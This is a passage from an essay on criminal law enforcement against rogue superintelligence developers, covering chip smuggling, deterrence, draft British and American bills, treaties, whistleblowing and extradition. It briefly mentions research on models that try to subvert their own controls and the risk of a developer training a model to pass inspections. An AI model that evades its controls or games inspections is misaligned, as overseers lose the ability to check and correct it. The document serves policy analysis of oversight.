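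The forbidden sales came to about $45 million. If all of that had been profit, a $140 million penalty would deter a company that put its chance of being caught above roughly one in three. Actual profits were smaller, so a lower chance would be enough to deter it. But this calculation applies to shareholders. A sales manager who earns a commission on such a deal and expects to leave before an investigation begins has little reason to care what the company will pay.

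Corporate cases can also take too long to stop anything. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei and three affiliates on 10 of 12 counts, including fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The case had drawn international attention in 2018, and in the eight years since, Huawei has become an AI chip maker and a competitor to Nvidia. Huawei says it will appeal.

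### The chance of being caught

The threat that smugglers face depends on how many get away with it. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year, which is fairly close to the CNAS central estimate.

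If smugglers kept up the central rate in 2025, they moved about 280,000 chips in two years. Four of the American cases have figures that allow a comparison:

- Hsu's case involved about 7,000 chips and the Tampa case 400.
- The $510 million of Super Micro servers and Lui's $300 million come to roughly 20,000 chips at $40,000 each.

Together, the four cases cover about 28,000 chips, or 10% of the total. But prosecutors describe the Super Micro conspiracy as an attempt to divert all $2.5 billion worth of servers. If all of those servers went to China, the cases would cover about 77,000 chips.

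| Chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | Share in charged cases, counting $510 million for Super Micro | Share in charged cases, counting $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (lowest CNAS rate) | More than 100% | More than 100% |
| 280,000 (central rate) | 10% | 28% |
| 600,000 (an assumed high rate of 300,000 a year) | 5% | 13% |

The lowest rate is too low if the charges are even roughly right, since four cases alone would exceed it. The other percentages are somewhat too high, because some of Lui's alleged shipments date from 2023 and agents intercepted part of Hsu's.

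A smuggler cares about the chance that the authorities will catch his own scheme, which can differ a lot from the share of smuggled chips that moved in charged schemes. At the central rate, and with the lower figure for Super Micro, about 252,000 chips moved in schemes that American prosecutors have not charged. If those schemes averaged 7,000 chips, like Hsu's, there were 36 of them, and prosecutors have charged 4 of 40 schemes, or 10%. If they averaged 1,000 chips, there were 252, and prosecutors have charged fewer than 2%.

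More charges will probably follow. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) dates Lui's alleged exports to 2023 and 2024, about two years before his arrest, and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case. But some people will never stand trial, including most of the buyers in China.

With a 10% chance of punishment, a five-year sentence means an expected six months in prison, and a one-year sentence means about five weeks. Plenty of people would accept that for a share of several million dollars. The founder in the earlier example, who valued success as much as avoiding ten years in prison, would be deterred only if they believed the chance of punishment was above 50%, even with a full 20-year sentence. An AI limit enforced no better than the chip controls would be far too weak to deter that founder.

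### Why counting prosecutions misleads

These figures cover only people who went ahead with smuggling, so they don't show that the threat of prison has no effect. A server salesman who turned down a suspicious order for fear of arrest does not appear in any court file.

The number of prosecutions depends on both how many people offend and what share of them the police catch. One country could have 200 smuggling schemes a year and a 3% chance of catching each, while another has 20 schemes and a 30% chance. Both would average six prosecutions a year, although deterrence has worked better in the second. If prosecutions then doubled in either country, the cause could be better policing or more smuggling.

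In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) calculates a total of roughly $974 million across four of the federal cases. The total helps show the scale of the problem, but it combines the value of servers in some cases with wire payments in another. It also can't show what would have happened without the law.

The price of restricted chips inside China would be a better guide to whether prosecutions deter smuggling. Smugglers who fear prison want more money for the risk, so effective enforcement should widen the gap between Chinese and American prices. Demand also affects the gap, so researchers would need to compare prices just before and just after a major arrest. This would resemble Bhattacharya and Daouk's work on insider trading, in which investors responded to the first prosecution but not to the passage of the law.

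The US government does not seem to think arrests are enough. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require a licence unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States. That exception may leave a gap. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Some of these deals may be legal, in which case criminal penalties would not deter them.

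### An export that anyone could copy

Software is harder to control than chips, which have to be physically shipped. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. At the time, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad without a licence was a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. Other people put the program on the internet, and it soon spread around the world.

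Federal investigators began looking into Zimmermann in 1993. He said he had not exported anything himself. While the investigation continued, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the controls did not cover printed books. Anyone abroad who bought a copy could scan the pages and rebuild the program. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging him or explaining why.

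Zimmermann faced possible imprisonment for nearly three years, which must have been hard on him, but no outcome of the case could have undone the program's release. The controls worked much better on companies, which had products to sell and offices that could be raided. Netscape, which then made the leading web browser, gave foreign users a version with weaker encryption until the government relaxed its rules. But the law did not stop a lone programmer who gave his work away because he believed in it, which is an uncomfortable precedent for a limit meant to stop rogue AI developers.

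A thief who wants to keep the information secret can be easier to stop, if noticed in time, than someone like Zimmermann, who wanted publicity. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly involved with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

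Ding's crime differed from a breach of export controls or of a development limit because trade-secret law protects the owner of the information. Google could lawfully have done almost anything with the files Ding copied, including building a more dangerous model. The law would help against a group that stole a model from its developer, but not against a developer who broke a limit with its own research. The law was slow even against a thief, since Ding began copying in 2022 and Google discovered it only late in 2023.

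### From chips to model weights and ideas

Hardware suits criminal enforcement better than anything else an AI limit might cover. Chips are expensive, a large project needs thousands of them, and police can seize them. Buying them leaves payment records and shipping papers, and a lie in those papers makes wilfulness much easier to prove.

A developer who breaks a limit in his own country would leave less evidence of this kind than a smuggler. He could buy chips openly from an American supplier and would not have to lie to anyone until he started the training run. He would also risk discovery fewer times. If each shipment or purchase carries an independent 5% chance of exposure, a smuggler who makes 20 shipments has a 64% chance of being exposed at least once, while a developer who needs only one purchase has a 5% chance.

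Jurors may also find a developer who breaks an AI limit more sympathetic than someone who illegally exports chips. John Eisenberg, who heads the Justice Department's national security division, called the technology that these chips power "the defining technology of the era" and promised to protect America's advantage in it. It is easy to condemn a man for selling that advantage to a rival, but a developer who used the same chips to build a more powerful model in California could say he was doing what the government wanted.

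Model weights, the trained numbers that make up a finished model, are more like Zimmermann's program. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. In January 2025, the United States adopted export controls on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but in May, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule.

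The threat of prison could still discourage an employee from copying the weights, since laboratories restrict who can access them and can keep records of access. Once the weights are published, punishing the person responsible cannot reverse the leak. Chip controls would help only a little by then, because running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. A single server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just about enough to hold the model, whereas training would have taken thousands of chips.

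Research ideas are even harder to control. A researcher can explain a better training method over lunch or post it anonymously, and a competitor might think of it independently. Roth's conviction shows that a court can imprison someone for sharing knowledge, but his knowledge came from a military contract, and his university had told him beforehand that it was controlled. Most AI research is not done under such a contract, and much of it is public before anyone recognises its importance.

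Lawmakers could require licences for a few clearly described kinds of research, with a written warning to everyone who works on them. This would come closest to the conditions under which prosecutors convicted Roth. It would reach researchers inside known laboratories but miss a person who has an idea at home and tells nobody.

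## How a hidden project could be found and stopped in time

If a superintelligence caused an irreversible catastrophe, imprisoning its developer would not help the victims. Criminal law can protect people only if it lets the authorities act before the work is finished and somebody notices the work in time.

### Charges that need no finished system

The law of attempt punishes people who intend a crime and get part of the way to committing it. English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and courts have sometimes read this strictly. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man entered the grounds of a school where he had no reason to be and left behind a rucksack containing a kitchen knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached a pupil. American federal courts look for a "substantial step"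 towards the crime, which usually lets the police act earlier. Buying 3,000 chips for an illegal training run would probably be a substantial step in an American federal court, but an English court might call it mere preparation.

ControlAI's draft avoids this difficulty by making preparation the main offence. Under clause 7, someone who bought chips to develop a superintelligence could already have committed the full crime. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 similarly allows a life sentence for a person who prepares for a terrorist act and intends to commit it.

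A conspiracy charge can be brought even earlier. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), police seized a truckload of drugs and then used the truck to catch the people who came for it. The Supreme Court held that a conspiracy does not end just because the police have made its goal impossible. Authorities could therefore disconnect a project's chips and still charge people who later joined the plan without knowing it had failed.

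But a conspiracy needs at least two people, and the law does not treat software as a person who can agree to a crime. A founder working only with AI agents therefore could not be guilty of conspiracy, and prosecutors would have to rely on attempt or on an offence like the one in clause 7.

### Warrants, arrests and court orders

An American judge can issue a search warrant if there is probable cause to believe that a place contains evidence of a crime. An English magistrate generally needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a serious offence to issue one. Under clause 7, the offence begins on the first day of work. If the law instead punished only the harm a system caused, the police might have no offence to investigate until it was too late.

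English police can also arrest a person they reasonably suspect is about to commit an offence. They can usually hold a suspect for 24 hours without charge, or up to 96 hours for a serious offence if a magistrate agrees. A training run may continue while its operators are in custody, so the officers would need the power to stop the machines and somebody with them who knew how to do it without destroying the evidence.

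A court can order a project's machines shut down. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and it can last 14 days before the judge has to renew it. Someone who disobeys can be jailed for contempt of court until they comply. A jailed founder then has a reason to stop the project, because complying ends the detention, whereas a fixed 20-year sentence continues whatever the founder does.

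Court orders work less well on information. In 1979 the US government got an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material.

### Powers in the British draft

ControlAI's draft adds powers that the Home Secretary could use without going to court first:

| Power | When the Home Secretary could use it | What it does |
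|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection (clause 25) | The target has monitoring duties, or there are reasonable grounds to suspect illegal development or automated research | Inspectors enter premises, copy records and test AI systems |
| Suspension notice (clause 26) | Reasonable belief in a past, present or likely breach, and in a material risk from continuing | Stops an activity or the use of equipment for a stated period |
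| Preservation notice (clause 27) | The material may be relevant to an investigation or to enforcing the Act | Forbids deleting or altering it |
| Emergency direction (clause 29) | A model's dangerous skills have reached, or are approaching, a level that threatens national security | Stops or changes the work for up to six months, renewable |

The emergency direction is the most unusual, because it requires no breach of the law. A laboratory that had obeyed every rule would still have to stop if its model unexpectedly became very good at breaking into networks. The Home Secretary would have to state the evidence and, before any renewal, explain the reasons to Parliament.

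Inspectors could order the developer not to watch their tests or keep copies, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the next inspection. Inspectors could not enter a private home, so the police would need an ordinary warrant to search one. Clause 25 also gives inspectors no power to force a door. Obstructing an inspector or ignoring a notice carries up to two years in prison. That would deter a compliance officer more than a founder who already faces a life sentence. Ignoring a notice would still give prosecutors good evidence of recklessness, since clause 8 requires courts to consider whether the accused acted on warnings.

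The draft has two gaps. Clause 25 allows inspections on suspicion of developing a superintelligence, but it does not mention suspicion of operating one, which is the more likely charge against a group that has stolen a finished model. The draft also gives the government no direct way to make an innocent cloud company cut off a customer. A suspension notice can go only to someone who has broken the law or is likely to, and an emergency direction can go only to whoever develops or operates the model. The government could warn the company about its customer and argue that it would break the law by continuing the service, but a direct power to order the disconnection would be quicker.

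### Records of chips and computing

The authorities can use these powers only after they become suspicious. The best early evidence of a large training run is its hardware. The 30,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, intelligence work and inspections to locate both existing and new chips. A register of new sales alone would miss chips that companies already own or that smugglers have moved.

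The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to move to a monitored site. According to MIRI's *Summary*, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. At the speed assumed earlier, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24.

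Inspectors at monitored sites would also check which training methods people used. An unfamiliar algorithm, even in a small training run, would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

Many developers rent chips, so cloud companies hold much of the evidence. Under clause 12 of the British draft, designated suppliers would regularly give the government the name of every customer using more than a set share of their capacity. An absolute number of chips would be a better test. If the share were 5%, a supplier with 200,000 chips would not have to name a customer using 9,000, even though 9,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about a month.

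The draft's duty to report suspicious customers would come with government guidance on what counts as suspicious. British banks and other businesses already have a similar duty for money laundering, and they send the National Crime Agency more than 800,000 reports a year. A cloud company that feared a penalty might likewise report every unusual customer, and officials would have to find the few reports that mattered.

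American lawmakers are not as far along. Senator Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act went to a Senate committee in September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* page. The bill would have officials propose ways to monitor hardware and cloud computing.

### Evaluators inside laboratories

Records of chips and electricity show that a data centre is in use, but people inside a laboratory can see what the data centre is being used for. In autumn 2026, two of the leading developers began to let outside evaluators in.

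Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting employee-like access and would publish its findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

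In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. That concern is also reasonable for a law against rogue developers, and a regulator could read the full version in private.

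It can be hard to tell whether a laboratory has crossed a line. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If crossing it had been a crime, a prosecutor would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what experts with extensive inside access considered only plausible.

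OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo would spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week review of the company's alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short but welcomed it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

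Embedded evaluators would be useful for enforcing a development limit mainly because they have early access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A laboratory could similarly break a limit months before it had anything to release.

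Companies choose whether to admit these evaluators, however, and a company that planned to break the law would not admit them. A law could make their presence compulsory, require them to report suspected violations to the regulator, and treat their expulsion as grounds for an inspection. They would probably be most useful against a team hiding its work from its employer, because management would want them to find that work.

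### Interviewing researchers

For research that needs few chips, MIRI's treaty relies on watching people. The text on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, suggests that inspectors could interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work on neighbouring ones. They could also track where these people live and work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher who discovered a forbidden method by accident would have a secure way to report it.

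According to an estimate in the treaty proposal, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. That is few enough to interview, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose inspectors interview 10,000 researchers, ten of whom work on an illegal project. If the interviews raise suspicion about 90% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent, inspectors will suspect nine guilty people and about 500 innocent ones. Suspicion from an interview could therefore justify investigating someone further, but would hardly justify arresting them.

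A shorter list would produce fewer false suspicions. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. If three people on a list of 150 were involved in an illegal project, the same interviews would produce about three correct suspicions and seven false ones. However, Luan's figure is one executive's impression of whom he would trust with that much compute. A rogue founder might settle for less experienced people, especially now that AI agents do more of the research.

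### The chance that an insider reports

The people who work on a project know more about it than any inspector. Suppose n people know about an illegal project, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it before it is finished. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99^n

For 150 people this is about 78%, and for 10 people about 10%.

Luan was counting people able to do the work, whereas n is the number of people who know about one particular project, so his 150 is not a suitable value for n. n can be larger than the staff, since it includes suppliers, relatives and people who turned down a job. A founder who approached 50 specialists to hire ten would have at least 50 potential witnesses, and a 39% chance that one of them would talk. The people who refused would probably be more willing than the staff to report the project.

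The assumption that people decide independently is doubtful, because colleagues hear the same justifications and a founder picks people who already believe in the project. Suppose that in half of all projects nobody would ever report, while in the other half each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1%, but the third column shows that a large project is then much less likely to be reported. The last column assumes that people decide independently but that the authorities act on only half of the reports.

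| People who know | Independent, 1% each | Half of projects completely loyal | Authorities act on half of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| 150 | 78% | 48% | 53% |

People may also become less likely to report as the group grows, because each assumes that somebody else will. None of the outsiders who knew about He Jiankui's experiment is known to have reported it. On the other hand, the 1% is each person's chance of reporting over the whole project. If it were 1% per month, even a ten-person project lasting six months would have a 45% chance of exposure.

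The 1% figure is invented, and a good law could raise each person's chance of reporting. If ten people each had a 10% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report would be 65%.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities have tried to uncover secret cartels by offering leniency, a reduction or waiver of punishment for an offender who reports the offence and helps the investigation. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first company to report a cartel before an investigation begins. The promise also covers the company's employees if they admit their part and cooperate.

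An offer of immunity works partly by making conspirators afraid of each other. Suppose an engineer on an illegal AI project expects a five-year sentence if the police find it and puts the chance of that at 10%. The expected sentence is half a year. The engineer would lose a job and several friends by reporting the project, which seems as bad as a year in prison, so the engineer keeps quiet even if offered full immunity. Now suppose the engineer has ten colleagues and thinks each has a 5% chance of confessing first. The chance of discovery rises to 46% and the expected sentence to 2.3 years, so reporting becomes the better choice.

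The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) therefore models how the number of discovered cartels should change after a leniency policy begins. If leniency helps the authorities find cartels, discoveries should rise sharply soon after the policy starts. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level because there are fewer left to find. Miller applied the model to 20 years of American cases and found a pattern consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence.

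Evidence from Europe is less encouraging. Steffen Brenner studied cases from 1990 to 2003 and found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme had made collusion harder. That programme left companies unsure how much leniency they would get. The Commission did not promise full immunity to the first qualifying company until 2002, too late for most of Brenner's data. In laboratory experiments, leniency has generally led to fewer cartels, but in some experiments the cartels that still formed charged higher prices.

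Leniency can also backfire if confessions keep investigators so busy that they stop looking for offenders who have not confessed. A group whose members all stay silent would then be safer than it was without leniency.

Leniency could work less well against a rogue AI project than against a cartel. Cartel members are rival companies, and each may profit from the others' downfall. The staff of an AI project work together every day and may believe they are saving the world. Offers to individuals therefore matter more than offers to companies. Cécile Aubert, Patrick Rey and William Kovacic argued in 2006 that rewarding individual employees could deter cartels more effectively than leniency for companies alone.

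But the usual way of funding rewards for informants would not work in cases against small groups. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and there may be nothing to collect from three people with rented chips. The government would have to pay a fixed reward from its own funds.

### Self-reporting and immunity in the British draft

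Clause 23 of ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to create a self-reporting scheme with two parts. Under the first, which covers accidents, a laboratory that had taken the prescribed precautions could report an unexpected result without fear of being charged. The second, which is closer to cartel leniency, would reduce the liability of anyone who gave material help in investigating another person's offence, provided they did so before coming under investigation themselves.

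The draft does not specify how large the reduction would be. An engineer facing a possible life sentence would want to know whether reporting meant immunity or 20 years, and the European experience suggests that vague promises do not work well. The deadline is also too strict. Someone who revealed the location of a project's machines after the police had begun to investigate, but before they had found anything, could still prevent a disaster, yet would have to hope that a judge gave credit for cooperation at sentencing. American cartel policy allows leniency in some cases after an investigation has begun.

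Clause 24 would set up anonymous channels for whistleblowers and make retaliation against them a crime. It would also give them immunity, but the wording appears to contain a drafting mistake. The immunity covers only prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, while the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, the clause protects someone who hid documents from an inspector but not someone who helped to build a superintelligence. A court might read it more broadly, since the penalties and the rule about helpers are in Part 4. An engineer deciding whether to report a project should not have to rely on that, and replacing "Part" with "Act" would solve the problem.

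To qualify for immunity, the whistleblower must also have acted in good faith and taken reasonable steps to prevent breaches. This could exclude the most useful witness, a person who joined the project willingly and then changed their mind. The clause's stated purpose is also odd, because it refers to reports of "accidental or unintended" events, while whistleblowers usually report deliberate acts.

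The protections could also start later than the penalties. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the government would have six months to write the rules for both schemes. For up to three months, people could face life imprisonment without any of the promised protection for coming forward.

### Whistleblowers today

Current laws mostly protect whistleblowers' jobs. California's SB 53 covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. Frontier developers may not punish them for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. An engineer who maintains data software would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct.

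The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers in any industry who report a crime in the public interest. In the US Congress, AI-specific whistleblower protections are still only proposed, in a discussion draft from Rep. Trahan and a bill from Rep. Lieu.

Laws that protect whistleblowers from dismissal address the main fear of employees at ordinary laboratories, but they don't protect members of a criminal project from prison, which those people mainly fear. If governments make AI development a crime, they will need to offer immunity as well as job protection, or people who would have spoken up while the work was legal may stay silent.

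### Cheaper training leaves less time

All these methods work better on large, slow projects, and AI projects can become smaller and faster as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites 2024 research which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so inspectors must watch smaller and smaller clusters. A single sudden advance can cut the computation needed even more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

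Progress has probably sped up since then. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. These estimates do not measure training costs directly, because models also improve when developers spend more on computation.

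Today, a cluster at the treaty's limit of 16 chips would need five years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, then three years from now the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 67 days. If efficiency improved twice as fast, that point would come in 18 months. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, although such research is much harder to detect than a room full of chips.

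Faster projects also give investigators less time. Suppose the authorities have a 5% chance each month of discovering a hidden project. Over 12 months, the chance of discovery is 46%. That would deter the founder in the earlier example, who would give up if the chance of arrest before success was above one in three. If better methods cut the project to four months, the chance of discovery falls to 19%, and the founder goes ahead. Investigators would need a monthly chance of about 14% to bring it back to 46%.

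## Developers beyond the reach of the courts

Police powers usually end at the border. A developer who fears a raid in London or San Francisco can move the chips, the staff or themselves to another country. Companies hoping to edit embryos have already looked for places with permissive rules. An AI project could move more easily, because its researchers can control rented chips from anywhere with a good internet connection.

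### Jurisdiction and extradition

Under international law, a state may punish crimes committed on its territory (territorial jurisdiction) and crimes that its citizens commit abroad (nationality jurisdiction). Britain and the United States use nationality jurisdiction sparingly, but both use it for weapons of mass destruction. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies to British nationals anywhere in the world, and the American ban on making nuclear weapons covers American nationals abroad.

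A court with jurisdiction still needs the defendant brought before it. Extradition is the formal process by which one country hands a suspect to another, normally under a treaty. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the act must be a crime in both countries.

In May 2000 the "Love Bug" computer virus spread around the world from the Philippines and caused billions of dollars in damage. Investigators identified a suspect, Onel de Guzman, but the Philippines had no law against writing such a program. Prosecutors dropped the case, and the United States could not extradite him because his alleged act was not a crime in the Philippines. The Philippines passed a law within weeks, but it did not cover earlier acts.

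This problem could arise even between two countries that ban dangerous AI. Suppose the American and British bills both became law, and an American founder broke the pause by training a video generator with more than 10^25 operations, then flew to London. The British draft has no cap on computation, so a British judge might find no matching crime and refuse extradition. Ignoring the British precautions on precursor skills would not qualify for extradition either, because a laboratory would face only a fine, and the treaty between the two countries covers only offences punishable by at least a year in prison.

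Prosecutors can sometimes get round a mismatch between two countries' laws by charging the suspect with lying instead. The United States wanted to try Ian Norris, the British former head of the engineering company Morgan Crucible, for price-fixing. In 2008 the House of Lords ruled that price-fixing alone had not been a crime in England at the time. But obstructing justice was a crime in both countries, so Britain eventually extradited him on those charges, and an American judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Prosecutors would not have this option against a rogue developer who told no lies.

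Many countries also refuse to extradite their own nationals. Russia and Brazil have constitutional bans, with a narrow exception in Brazil for naturalised citizens, and Chinese law forbids it too. Such a country may offer to try the suspect itself, but it can do so only if its own law covers the act. A severe penalty can also prevent extradition. Portugal's constitution forbids extraditing someone who could receive a life sentence unless the other country guarantees not to impose or carry out that sentence, so Britain would have to give up the draft's maximum penalty to get a developer back from Portugal.

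### A British executive abroad, and a foreign one in Britain

ControlAI's draft bases jurisdiction on territory alone, regardless of a person's nationality. Under clause 38, a person commits an offence only if the activities take place in the United Kingdom, though it is enough for a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps to happen there.

The clause sets strict rules for foreigners who use laboratories or data centres in Britain. An executive in California who sets the technical goals of a London laboratory counts as acting in the United Kingdom. So does one who causes a British data centre to carry out most of a training run, even without ever visiting the country. Britain would still need to have these people extradited, and an American court would currently refuse because the United States has no matching crime.

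A British executive who moves to Abu Dhabi and controls a laboratory there commits no offence if all its staff and chips are there too, because clause 38(4) excludes activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom.

If she runs the same laboratory from an office in London, the answer is less clear. Prosecutors could argue that her decisions are a substantial part of the organisational steps. Clause 7 also forbids activities designed to *facilitate* the development of a superintelligence, and they could argue that her hiring calls and payments in London are such activities in their own right. Her lawyers would reply that the relevant activity is the training, which happens abroad. The prosecution has the better argument, since otherwise London would be a safe headquarters for a project that would be illegal in Britain, but the draft should settle the point.

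Parliament could close most of the gap by applying the offence to British nationals everywhere, as the Chemical Weapons Act does. The executive in Abu Dhabi would then risk arrest whenever she came home. The offence would still not cover her foreign colleagues. Britain could have her extradited only if her conduct were also a crime in the United Arab Emirates.

For projects abroad, the draft relies mostly on the government rather than the courts. Clause 32 would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban. Clause 34 would require plans for responding to a superintelligence being developed in another country, including roles for the armed forces and intelligence services.

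### The American bill and conduct abroad

The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September describes a ban on any "person or entity" developing or deploying superintelligence. That wording could be read as applying anywhere, but the summary does not mention conduct abroad. Stan calls the bill introduced later that month a ban "in the US".

The difference matters because the Supreme Court presumes that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the Court made an exception for crimes that harm the government itself wherever they happen, such as defrauding it. The sponsors' summary gives a system that could overthrow the US government as an example of superintelligence, and a prosecutor might use the exception against an American who built such a system abroad. The argument would be weak against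 someone who had only broken the pause at 10^25 operations. Adding a sentence that extends the bill to American nationals abroad would remove the doubt.

According to the summary, the bill would rely on diplomacy for everyone else, making it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. If diplomacy failed, the ban would bind only the United States. Marcus thinks such a ban would guarantee that the country fell behind, according to InternetUA's *До 20 років в'язниці за суперінтелект* (2026).

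### Treaties that make governments punish people

A treaty can require its members to pass matching criminal laws, which removes the dual-criminality problem among them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best model. Under Article VII, each member must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids states to do, and must apply the same penalties to its nationals anywhere in the world.

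Article IX of MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty contains a similar but weaker duty. Each government would have to penalise restricted research, pass any laws needed to do so, and make the penalties severe enough to deter. But the duty covers "domestic researchers and organizations", and the article does not mention citizens who do the research abroad, so a government could comply fully without penalising the executive in Abu Dhabi.

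Governments have been slow to carry out the chemical weapons duty. Six years after the convention took effect, fewer than half of its members had complete legislation, and dozens still lacked it two decades later. Such delays would be more serious for an AI treaty, because a developer needs only one suitable country and would look for one that had not yet passed its law.

Prosecutions under these laws seem to be rare, though nobody appears to publish a full count. In the best-known American case, federal prosecutors used the chemical weapons law against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. She had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Bond received six years in prison, but in 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the law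 to cover a local assault. Lawmakers who copied a treaty's broad definition of dangerous AI into a criminal code could expect similar trouble.

The United Nations Security Council can act faster than a treaty conference because its binding resolutions apply to all UN members at once, without ratification. In April 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every member to prohibit "non-State actors" from making, acquiring or possessing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from helping or financing such work. Nearly all members have since reported to the committee that monitors the resolution, but the committee's 2022 review found substantial gaps in national laws. The committee offers help and keeps records but does not punish governments that fall short.

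A similar resolution on superintelligence could create matching crimes in almost every country. But any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto it, and they include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Resolution 1540 excludes people acting under a state's lawful authority, and an AI resolution with the same exception would not cover government laboratories.

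### A. Q. Khan and the state that sheltered him

The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose nuclear network prompted Resolution 1540, shows how a government can protect an offender from other countries' courts. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company that helped develop uranium centrifuges. He took designs and supplier lists home and led the enrichment programme that gave Pakistan material for its bomb. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not been properly summoned.

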